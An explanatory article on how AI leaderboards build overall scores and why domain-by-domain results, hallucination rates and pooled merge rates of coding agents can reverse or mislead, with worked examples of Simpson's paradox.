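# Overall rankings and domain-by-domain reliability in choosing an AI model

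## What does an overall ranking of AI models measure?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, usually by one number per model. This number, the *overall score*, combines a model's results across *domains*, which are fields or types of task such as law, mathematics or bug fixing. Many leaderboards call a domain a "category".

Suppose a health insurer wants one model to answer its lawyers' questions about statutes, check doses and diagnoses in medical files, and fix bugs in its software. The insurer is the model's *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model to use and is responsible for the results. It has run no tests of its own and has only a leaderboard on which Model A scores 83 and Model B scores 80. Whether that lead matters to the lawyers depends on how the publisher calculated the scores. Three methods are common: averaging over the questions of a test, fitting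 a rating to human votes, and combining many tests, or benchmarks, into a composite index.

### Averages over test questions

The simplest overall score is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. Sort the questions by domain and the same number becomes a weighted sum:

$$\text{overall score} = \sum_{d} w_d \, s_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the share of domain $d$ in the test and $s_d$ is the model's score in that domain. The shares add up to 1 and together form the *task mix*. A deployer's real work also has a task mix, such as the insurer's shares of legal, medical and coding requests.

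An invented test of 1,000 questions shows how much depends on the shares.

| | Coding | Medicine | Law | Average over questions | Average over domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 700 | 200 | 100 | | |
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 83% | 73.3% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Averaging over questions gives Model A 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 83. Averaging over domains, which counts the three domains equally, gives it (90 + 70 + 60) / 3 = 73.3. Model A leads by three points under the first rule and trails by almost seven under the second, although the same answers are scored in both cases.

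The average over questions counts every question the same, but it still reflects someone's decision to put 700 coding questions in the test, perhaps only because coding answers are easy to collect and check. The average over domains counts one legal question seven times as much as one coding question. Neither average reflects the insurer's mix of requests. If half its requests are legal, 30% medical and 20% coding, weighting the domain scores by those shares gives Model A 69 and Model B 80.

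Published tests involve the same decision. Terminal-Bench-Science tests models on research tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, the benchmark has 70 tasks: 19 from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the earth sciences. An average over tasks gives the life sciences 27% of the score and the earth sciences 11%, while an average over fields would give each field 20%.

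### Ratings from human votes

Many requests have no answer key, so the best-known leaderboard, Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), relies on votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, two randomly chosen models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie or two bad answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count if the voter already knew which models they were comparing.

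A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these votes into a ranking. Every AI model gets a rating $R$, and the gap between two ratings fixes the chance that one beats the other:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The fitting program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Some pairs of models meet more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being drawn, to keep frequent pairings from dominating the result. Only the gaps between ratings matter, because adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The factor of 400 comes from the Elo scale of chess, on which a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*).

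A lead of 100 points works out at 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. So the higher-rated model loses more than one vote in three. At 50 points its chance of winning is 57%. (Moondra and colleagues print 0.53 for that gap, which does not follow from their own formula.)

That 64% is the chance of winning across the prompts that Arena's visitors happen to bring. Like the test average, it is a weighted sum, in which each domain's win rate is multiplied by its share of the prompts. No editor sets these shares, but they still move when the site changes how it collects votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 May 2026 the site began counting votes from a new source, ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into contests between two models. These votes shifted the mix of prompts toward longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following. A model that is good at coding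 could gain from such a change without having improved.

A second difficulty for the insurer is that a vote records a preference. A visitor who asks about a drug interaction may prefer the clearer of two replies without being able to tell which is correct. Length and formatting can also sway votes. Arena has a statistical adjustment, "style control", that separates the effect of writing style from that of content, but it does not correct for false citations that voters fail to notice. Arena also publishes separate rankings for prompts in law and government and in medicine and healthcare, so the insurer can at least compare models in these fields without coding prompts affecting the results.

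### Composite indexes

A composite index combines several benchmarks, each with its own questions and scoring method. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely used example. Its current version, 5.0.1, has nine parts in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total score.

| Category | Part | What the model has to do | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
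| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for multi-week business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software and system work on a command line | 66 | 10% |
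| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, and hold back when unsure | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Here the publisher chose the weights openly. AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks, each make up 15% of the index, so one science task moves the index about 43 times as much as one factual question. That may be reasonable, since a research workflow takes much more work than recalling a date, but it is a judgement about importance that no measurement could settle.

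The publisher also has to put different kinds of results on one scale. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. With AA-Briefcase's official weight of 15%, 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points of the index. A different divisor would change how much AA-Briefcase counts, even if its official weight stayed the same.

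This index tells the insurer much less about law and health than about coding, which makes up a quarter of it. Of the index's nine parts, only AA-Omniscience has law and health among its listed subjects, along with business, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work and several medical tests, but reports them outside the index.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for specific fields, each with its own weights. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the Legal Index gives 30% to legal knowledge, 25% to AA-Briefcase, 15% to reasoning, 15% to avoiding made-up answers (three times its weight in the general index), 10% to long documents and 5% to work across business apps. The Healthcare & Medical Index gives 25% to medical knowledge and 15% to a test on long patient records. The weights are meant to reflect how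 often each ability comes up in the field's real tasks. Most of the underlying tests are the ones in the table above, but because the weights differ, the same model with the same answers gets a different score for each field.

The index's parts also change quickly. As recently as September 2026, Artificial Analysis' results page *AA-Omniscience* listed ten parts for the index, then in version 4.2, including a banking-support test and a test of scientific programming that the current version leaves out. Scores from different versions are not comparable, even though the index keeps the same name.

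The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works without hand-set weights. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the research group's introduction to the index, and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would flatter any model that had taken only easy ones. Epoch therefore estimates how able the models are and how hard the benchmarks are at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

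$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ stands for how capable the model is and $D_b$ for how hard the benchmark is. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores on that benchmark rise as models become more capable. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with a benchmark in place of the rival model, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Only the scores are known at the start. If two models both do worse on benchmark Y than on benchmark X, Y is the harder one. A third model that has taken only Y, and matched the better of the two there, is probably about as capable as that one, so the equation can predict its score on X. Epoch's program makes all such comparisons at once and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the whole table of scores. Epoch then rescales the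 results so that two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are at 130 and 150.

The slopes partly serve the purpose that weights serve in other rankings. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Between a capability of 140 and one of 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level more sharply and gives more evidence about which is better.

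The index still depends on which benchmarks people choose to include. The general pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* had to add 34 more to build a separate cybersecurity score. Cybersecurity skill therefore contributes almost nothing directly to the general index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, also states that the method assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities. When this assumption fails, it affects the scores of specialised models most, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain.

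### Wrong answers and missing answers

So far, a score has meant roughly the share of correct answers. When a model does not know an answer, it can invent one or *abstain*, which means declining to answer or admitting that it does not know. A plain average counts both as zero, although the difference matters a great deal in legal and medical work.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built their benchmark around this difference. The model works without search tools, under an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A second AI model then sorts each reply into one of four classes: correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). Several rates follow from the four counts, with $N = c + p + i + a$ as the total number of questions:

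- accuracy = $c / N$
- error rate = $i / N$
- abstention rate = $a / N$
- hallucination rate = $i / (p + i + a)$
- Omniscience Index = $100 \times (c - i) / N$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, rather than among all questions. It measures how often the model answers anyway when it does not know. Three invented models, each given 1,000 legal questions and with no partially correct answers, show how far the rates can diverge.

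| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 600 | 350 | 50 | 60% | 35% | 87.5% | 25 |
| Model D | 600 | 80 | 320 | 60% | 8% | 20% | 52 |
| Model E | 900 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 8% | 80% | 82 |

Models C and D are tied on accuracy, but Model C gives the insurer's lawyers more than four times as many wrong answers as Model D. When it states an answer, Model C is wrong 37% of the time, compared with 12% for Model D.

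The hallucination rate alone can mislead, as Model E shows. Model E gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on four out of five of the questions it cannot answer, but there are so few of these that it produces exactly as many wrong answers as Model D. A deployer who wants to know how many errors will reach the lawyers needs the error rate. The hallucination rate matters more when the questions are harder than those in the test, because the model will then guess on many more questions it cannot answer. *Domain reliability* covers how often a model is right in a domain, how often it abstains there when it cannot answer, and whether its stated confidence is believable.

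The Omniscience Index, called Net Score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, runs from −100 to 100. It adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for an abstention. A model that is right half the time and wrong half the time therefore scores 0, as does a model that never answers, a limitation that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The equal penalty is another choice of weights, and a wrong answer about a dose in a medical file could easily justify subtracting ten points instead of one.

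These differences shrink in the overall Intelligence Index, where AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. If Models C and D performed on all 3,000 questions as they do in the table, each would get 6 points for accuracy, but Model C would get 0.6 points for the hallucination component and Model D would get 4. A gap of 270 wrong answers per thousand would become a gap of 3.4 points on the leaderboard, about what a model gains by completing 16 more of the 70 science tasks.

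## Can a model lead overall and lose in every domain?

On the invented 1,000-question test, Model A scored 83% overall and Model B scored 80%, although Model B did better in both medicine and law. This is a *domain reversal*, in which the model that is better overall is worse in at least one domain. Model A's lead came from coding, so an insurer that needed a model only to fix bugs could safely have followed the overall ranking.

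In the more extreme case of *Simpson's paradox*, one model is better in every domain but worse when the domains are pooled. A deployer who goes by the overall score then picks the weaker model for every kind of request.

Simpson's paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who published a medical example in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reprints his figures for 52 patients.

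| | Men | Women | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 8 of 13 recovered (62%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Untreated | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

In Simpson's example, the treatment seems to help men and women separately, but not patients overall. This is because men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and women made up two thirds of the treated group but less than half of the untreated group. The treatment's advantage disappears in the combined figures but does not reverse. According to *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013) by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a full reversal had already appeared in a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, and Colin Blyth was the first to call it a paradox, in 1972.

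AI researchers often use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but the results for ambiguous contexts showed one for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper relates this to Simpson's paradox, although only some of the subgroups differ from the total. In *De-paradox Tree*, Teng and Lin (2026) also count cases in which some subgroups show the same direction as the total and others show the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the reversal to appear in every subgroup. This stricter definition is more useful for reading leaderboards, because an overall leader can lose in some domains on any test but can lose in all of them only under special conditions.

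### Why an ordinary test rules it out

Suppose two models answer the same questions and the overall score is a plain average. Write $a_d$ and $b_d$ for the scores of A and B in domain $d$, and $w_d$ for the domain's share of the test. The difference between the overall scores is then

$$S_B - S_A = \sum_d w_d\, b_d - \sum_d w_d\, a_d = \sum_d w_d\,(b_d - a_d)$$

If B is better in every domain, every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive and B also leads overall.

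The leader on such a test must therefore have won at least one domain, though perhaps only one, as Model A did. The proof works for any weights that are the same for both models, so it also covers averages over domains and composite indexes. For example, a model that is ahead on all nine parts of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is ahead on the index.

The proof fails if the models face different mixes of tasks, which is normal in records of real use. It also fails, even on a fixed test, if the score is a ratio whose denominator depends on the model.

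### Different work for different models

Suppose two other models, again called A and B, each handled 1,000 tasks at a software company. A received mostly easy tasks and B mostly hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 70% |
| Model B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 77.5% |

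B does better than A on both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall success rate is more than 20 points lower. The last column removes the distortion by giving easy and hard tasks equal weight for both models: (90 + 50) / 2 = 70 for A and (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5 for B. Statisticians call this *standardising* to a common mix. By the proof above, any common mix puts B ahead, and the choice of mix affects only the size of its lead, from 5 points if all tasks are easy to 10 if all are hard. Standardising requires results for both models in every domain, so it would be impossible here if B had never received an easy task.

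Unequal mixes are necessary for the paradox here, but not sufficient. A model's pooled rate always lies between its worst and best domain rates, so if B's worst rate had been above A's best, no mix could have put A ahead. The difference in difficulty between domains must be large enough to outweigh the difference between the models. In the example, each model's rates on easy and hard tasks are 35 to 40 points apart, while the two models differ by only 5 to 10 points within each domain. A much milder imbalance would also have produced the paradox. If 90% of A's tasks are easy, B falls behind overall when fewer than about 74% of its own tasks are easy (0.60 + 0.35 × 0.74 ≈ 0.86).

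Pavlides and Perlman simulated random tables in 2009 and put the chance of a reversal at no more than 3%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adds that the figure's practical value depends on their sampling assumptions. Those assumptions fit AI use poorly because people don't assign work to models at random. For example, a team that saves its most expensive model for its hardest problems creates the imbalance shown in the table.

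Some tasks can make up far more of a model's use than others. *State of AI* (2026) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Creative roleplay made up 52% of the use of open-source models and programming 15–20%, according to Empirical Economics of AI's summary of the study. If OpenRouter published a satisfaction rate for each model, an open model's rate could largely reflect its roleplay. The rate for a rival whose customers mainly write code would reflect its coding, so comparing the two rates would be a poor way to judge either skill.

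Vote platforms are better protected. In an Arena contest both models answer the same prompt, so a model that wins most of its contests against one particular rival in every domain also wins most of them overall. But a rating also depends on contests with other models, and there the prompts can differ. Suppose A and B have never met, but both have played against C:

| | Wins on coding prompts | Wins on legal prompts | Share of coding prompts | Wins overall | Rating relative to C |
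|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 40% | 90% | 67% | +123 |
| Model B | 75% | 45% | 10% | 48% | −14 |

B does better against C in both fields, but A's overall rating is 137 points higher. The Bradley–Terry formula corrects for the strength of a model's opponents but not for the difficulty of its prompts. Arena limits the problem by drawing models at random, so models on the site at the same time should get similar prompts. The risk is greater for models that collected their votes in different periods, because Arena's mix of prompts changes over time, as it did in May 2026.

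Model rankings change a lot when researchers break Arena votes down by topic. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports one category in which three Claude models were in the top five, although none of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20. This is an ordinary domain reversal, and it would be Simpson's paradox only if one of those three models had beaten a model ranked above it overall in every category.

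The overall rating gap between two models can also be smaller than their gap in every field, even if both have the same mix of votes. Suppose A beats C in 90% of coding votes and 50% of legal votes, while B beats C in 75% and 25%. A is then 191 points ahead of B in each field. If the fields are pooled in equal shares, A wins 70% of its votes and B wins 50%, so A still ranks above B, but by only 147 points. This happens because ratings are logarithms of odds. On that scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, balanced groups do not guarantee that the overall figure lies between the figures for each group.

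### Ratios with a moving denominator

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions a model missed. That number differs from model to model, so the paradox can occur even when every model takes the same test. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 legal and 100 medical questions.

| | Law | Medicine | Both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: questions missed | 10 | 90 | 100 |
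| Model A: wrong answers | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Model A: hallucination rate | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| Model B: questions missed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model B: wrong answers | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Model B: hallucination rate | 40% | 10% | 37% |

B has a lower hallucination rate than A in both law and medicine, but A has the lower rate overall. When they do not know the answer, both models guess more often in law than in medicine. Nine tenths of B's missed questions are legal, so its overall rate is close to its legal rate of 40%. Most of A's missed questions are medical, so its overall rate is closer to its medical rate of 20%. Averaging the two domain rates instead of pooling the questions gives A 35% and B 25%, so a publisher could rank either model first using the same answers.

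When the models are ranked by error rate, with all questions in the denominator, the overall leader does not lose in every domain. A gives 5 wrong answers per hundred legal questions and 18 per hundred medical ones, while B gives 36 and 1. A is therefore safer in law, B is safer in medicine, and A makes fewer errors in total. B has the lower hallucination rate in law but would still give the insurer's lawyers about seven times as many wrong answers as A, because it misses nine times as many questions.

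Two other popular measures have the same weakness: precision, which is the share of correct answers among those a model chose to give, and cost per solved task, which is the total bill divided by the number of successes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* that accuracy avoids this weakness because each question adds exactly one to the denominator, whatever the model does. They studied a related problem in training, where a program improves a score averaged over single examples, but researchers care about the score for the whole dataset. The two scores are identical for accuracy, but for precision and several other measures, a model can improve on the first while getting worse on the second. The Omniscience Index also avoids the weakness because it divides by all questions.

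### Two studies of coding agents

Evidence from real work comes from AIDev, a public collection of *pull requests* that coding agents submitted on the software platform GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project that its maintainers can merge or reject. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents have changed a lot since then. In a newer count, Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, Claude Code has the highest merge rate, at 91.5%. The older data are still useful because several teams analysed them in different ways.

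*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the agents' different task mixes distorted their overall ranking. The study covers 7,156 closed pull requests from projects with permissive licences, each with at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator. The overall acceptance rates were 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex, 74.5% for Cursor, 71.9% for Claude Code, 68.0% for GitHub Copilot and 61.6% for Devin.

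Differences in the agents' work may have distorted the overall ranking. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation requests but only 66.1% of new features. Bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's requests, while new features made up more than half of Claude Code's. Although Codex's acceptance rate was 16 points higher than Devin's overall, Devin did better on requests involving software tests, with 64.7% to Codex's 59.6%. Claude Code came first in documentation, with 92.3%, and in new features, with 72.6%.

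None of these reversals is well established. Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents within task types 64 times, and only 6 differences were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, five in bug fixes and one in new features. In all six, the better agent also had the higher overall rate, so none was a reversal. Claude Code's lead in documentation comes from about 13 requests. The study shows that some agents are clearly better than others at fixing bugs, but it doesn't establish whether the overall ranking is wrong for any task.

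The reversals look even weaker in the complete collection. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used AIDev without the filter, which gave 33,549 requests in ten task types. Codex beats Devin in all ten, including tests, where it leads by 84% to 50%. The only agents ahead of Codex in any task type are Claude Code in build configuration, with 8 requests, and Cursor in automated build-and-test pipelines, with 16.

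Their counts and rates can also be used to standardise the agents to the task mix of the whole collection. The table leaves out Claude Code, which had no requests in one of the ten types.

| | All requests, own task mix | All requests, common task mix | Reviewed requests only (Pinna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.8% | 82.8% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.1% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| Devin | 53.7% | 53.4% | 61.6% |
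| Copilot | 43.0% | 42.8% | 68.0% |

Standardising the mix changes each agent's rate by less than half a point. The agents' mixes do differ, but the effects nearly cancel out, so the gaps between agents remain. Which requests are counted matters far more. Copilot is 11 points behind Devin among all requests but 6 points ahead among reviewed ones.

One likely reason is that the agents submit their work at different stages. According to LogicStar, which tracks these pull requests, Copilot opens drafts without anyone's approval, while Codex creates a request only after a person has approved it. Many of Codex's failures may therefore never be counted in its merge rate. Trackers also disagree on whether to divide by all requests or only by closed ones. Merge rates thus have the same defect as hallucination rates, and standardising by task cannot fix it.

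The second study, *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to Simpson's paradox. It examines whether agents do better with human help. Yu, Wang and colleagues treated a line naming a co-author in the record of a change as a sign that a person had taken part. Across all 33,596 requests, maintainers merged 53.8% of those with a co-author and 79.8% of those without, so human help appears to make a merge much less likely, but the results look quite different when separated by agent.

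| | Share with a co-author | Merged with a co-author | Merged without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

Codex submitted 65% of all pull requests, almost never with a co-author, and maintainers merged most of them. It accounts for about 94% of the requests without a co-author, while Copilot and Devin account for about 84% of those with one. The pooled gap therefore reflects differences between Codex and those two agents far more than the difference between solo work and collaboration. If each agent has the same weight in both groups, equal to its share of all requests, the merge rate is 69.6% with a co-author and 61.2% without. Co-authored requests then go from a deficit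 of 26 points to an advantage of about 8.

Yu and colleagues call this a textbook case of Simpson's paradox, but they define the paradox as a reversal in a majority of the agents. It does not meet the strict definition, which requires a reversal in every agent, because Codex shows a small disadvantage for co-authored work, as the pooled result does. The differences for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are also small enough to be due to chance. The data firmly support only the conclusions that the pooled figure is misleading and that two agents show a large difference in the opposite direction.

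Even that difference may have little to do with human help. Comparing requests by the same agent within the same project reduces Devin's advantage from 33.5 points to 1.6, while Copilot's is still 36.2. But most of Copilot's solo requests consist of a single *commit*, or saved set of changes, and more than half are labeled unfinished. Adjusting for the number of commits lowers Copilot's advantage to 24.4 points. Among requests with several commits, it is 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. However, only 38 of Copilot's solo requests had several commits, so the true effect could be as large as about 22 points.

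A second measure gives a different result. GitHub records who wrote each commit and who applied it to the project. Maintainers merged 82.0% of pull requests in which people did both and 47.6% of those in which software did both. A gap of 25 to 49 percentage points remains among pull requests with similar numbers of commits, and within each agent that has enough data. But as Yu and colleagues point out, people may put their effort into pull requests that already look promising. Only an experiment that assigned human help at random could show whether that help raises the merge rate.

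### Which figure to believe

Simpson had already noticed that one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether to trust the total or the parts. He preferred the separate tables for men and women in the medical example, but the combined table in an example about a pack of playing cards. Pearl explains the difference in terms of cause and effect. In the medical example, sex influences recovery and is also associated with who gets the treatment, so a fair comparison has to hold it constant. The treatment cannot change a patient's sex, so holding sex constant hides none of the treatment's effects.

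The domain of a request is like sex in this example. A question about a statute is a legal question whichever model answers it. A deployer should therefore compare models domain by domain, and combine the results with weights that do not depend on the model:

$$P(\text{correct if the deployer picks model } m) = \sum_d P(\text{correct} \mid m, d)\, P(d)$$

Here $P(d)$ is the share of domain $d$ in all requests. The formula is the same standardisation that turned 86% against 63.5% into 70% against 77.5%. Pearl also gives a theorem that an action that raises the chance of success in each subgroup raises it in the whole population, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. A model that wins every domain is therefore the one to pick, and in the example with easy and hard tasks that model is B.

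The proviso can fail in practice, for example if the insurer's lawyers bring harder questions once they have a better model. Their success rate could then fall even though B is still the better choice for each question, and anyone who compared the pooled figures from before and after the switch would blame the model.

Sorting by something that the model itself caused can hide part of the model's effect or create a false one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average verbal score on the SAT, the American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but it fell among students with every school grade from A+ to C. Schools had become more generous with grades, so each grade lost its best students to the grade above and gained weaker ones from below. This lowered the average in every group although the students as a whole had not got worse,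 so the averages by grade are misleading here and the overall average is right.

The number of commits in a pull request may be a similar case. If a human partner helps by adding corrections, the extra commits are part of that help, and holding their number constant removes some of the benefit the comparison is meant to measure. But holding it constant is sensible if single-commit requests are mostly abandoned drafts. Yu and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, so the drop from 36.2 to 4.8 points does not prove that human help is useless. Controlling for the project is easier to justify, because a project normally exists before anyone chooses an agent for it.

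The same objection applies to the filter that Pinna and colleagues used, because whether anyone comments on a request can depend on what the agent submitted. In the complete collection, 98.2% of Codex's requests received no review comments. The task types are also open to doubt. A language model assigned them, and if it relied on the agents' own descriptions, the labels reflect those descriptions rather than what users wanted. The hallucination rate, by definition, covers only questions that the model missed, so the model's own answers determine which questions count. That makes it a poor basis for ranking models, though it is still useful for describing one model's behavior.

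"Sort by what was fixed before the choice of model" is a good working rule, but Pearl describes cases in which even an earlier characteristic should not be used for sorting, because it is the common result of two hidden causes. Suppose a project has written rules for contributors only if a company owns it or its maintainers are strict. Company ownership also influences the choice of agent, and strictness lowers the merge rate. Among projects with written rules, those that no company owns must then have strict maintainers. Sorting by written rules thus creates a link between the choice of agent and strictness, which makes the agents that companies prefer look better than they are. Sometimes neither the total nor the parts are right, because the decisive characteristic is missing from the data. Random assignment avoids these problems, and so does giving every model the same questions.

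Dong, Cai and Zhao object that Pearl is somewhat ad hoc in requiring a causal setting for every genuine case of the paradox. The hallucination example gives their objection some support, since the reversal occurs even though nobody gave the two models different work. The dispute changes little for a deployer, because choosing a model is an action and the deployer needs to know its effects.

A last danger is that someone may choose the groups after seeing the results. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)* (Percus and Percus, 2018) shows that any set of results can be split into two groups that both reverse the overall comparison. For example, if A solved 60 of its 100 tasks and B solved 70 of a different 100, the tasks could be split so that A has the higher success rate in both groups.

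| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 10 (100%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 60% |
| Model B | 70 of 80 (88%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 70% |

A now wins both groups. The method is to choose a first group in which A always succeeds and a second in which B always fails, then think of a plausible description for each. Less extreme splits look more natural and can still appear convincing. Percus and Percus consider two hospitals, where 90% of patients recover in one and 80% in the other. They calculate that a deliberately chosen split could favour the second hospital in both groups, with more statistical confidence than the original comparison gave the first.

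A shared test prevents this trick, because the proof applies to any way of dividing the questions. But a vendor could still pick out a single domain that flatters its model. In the invented test that began the comparison of Models A and B, Model B must have correctly answered at least 40 questions that Model A got wrong, 20 in medicine and 20 in law. Grouped together, these questions form a "domain" in which Model B scores 100% and Model A scores zero. If a vendor found a plausible name for that group, it could advertise the result, so a deployer should define its domains before looking at any scores.

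## How much do model rankings change from one domain to another?

On a shared test, the overall leader can lose some domains but not all of them. We need data to know how many it loses in practice, and by how much. The studies of pull requests did not firmly establish any reversal between coding agents. Larger collections of data contain either human votes, which record what people preferred, or tests and graded work, which record whether an answer was right or a piece of work was good enough.

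### Arena votes by topic

Arena has published 135,634 votes that visitors cast on 53 models between April and July 2025. For *Who Defines "Best"?*, a team at Yonsei University sorted the prompts behind these votes by topic. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt, and a clustering program grouped similar descriptions into 400 narrow topics. A second language model, with corrections by hand, grouped these into 53 broader topics, such as "Legal & Compliance" and "Medical & Clinical Analysis".

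The team then calculated each model's win rate in each of the 53 topics, leaving out ties, and compared the resulting order with the overall order. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s rank in the topic and its overall rank, and $n$ is the number of models. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 53 models, the formula also converts each correlation into a typical (root mean square) difference in rank.

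| Topic | Rank correlation with the overall order | Typical difference in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | over 0.93 | under 6 places |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 | 11 places |
| Web frontend (the visible part of websites) | 0.70 | 12 places |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 | 14 places |

These are the three highest and three lowest correlations. The other 47 topics lie in between, so for the insurer's legal and medical questions, a model's rank typically differs from its overall rank by 6 to 11 places, compared with about 22 if the two rankings were unrelated. The overall ranking is therefore informative in every topic, but a shift of 10 places among 53 models could easily change which one is best.

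In data processing, three Claude models from outside the overall top 20 reached the top five. The team gave a language model the winning and losing replies and asked it to explain the results. Its explanations centred on correct and precise handling of structured data. But the team had told it which replies won, so it might have produced equally plausible explanations for the opposite result.

Prompts that require such precision are rare on Arena. Programming and software development account for about 30% of the prompts, but many others are trivial. More than 1,000 are only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still chose a winner in 79% of those contests. In another 205, users ask how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". These votes count as much in the overall ranking as votes on a difficult spreadsheet.

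Some of the change in rankings between topics is luck. Excluding ties, there are about 98,000 votes, an average of 1,855 per topic. Each vote involves two of the 53 models, so an average model has about 70 votes per topic, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That alone would reorder models of similar quality. The team smoothed the win rates to reduce this noise, but if the smoothing pulls each model toward its own overall win rate, the ranking for a topic with few votes will resemble the overall ranking whatever its voters preferred. Unlike Bradley–Terry ratings, the win rates also don't account for the strength of a model's opponents.

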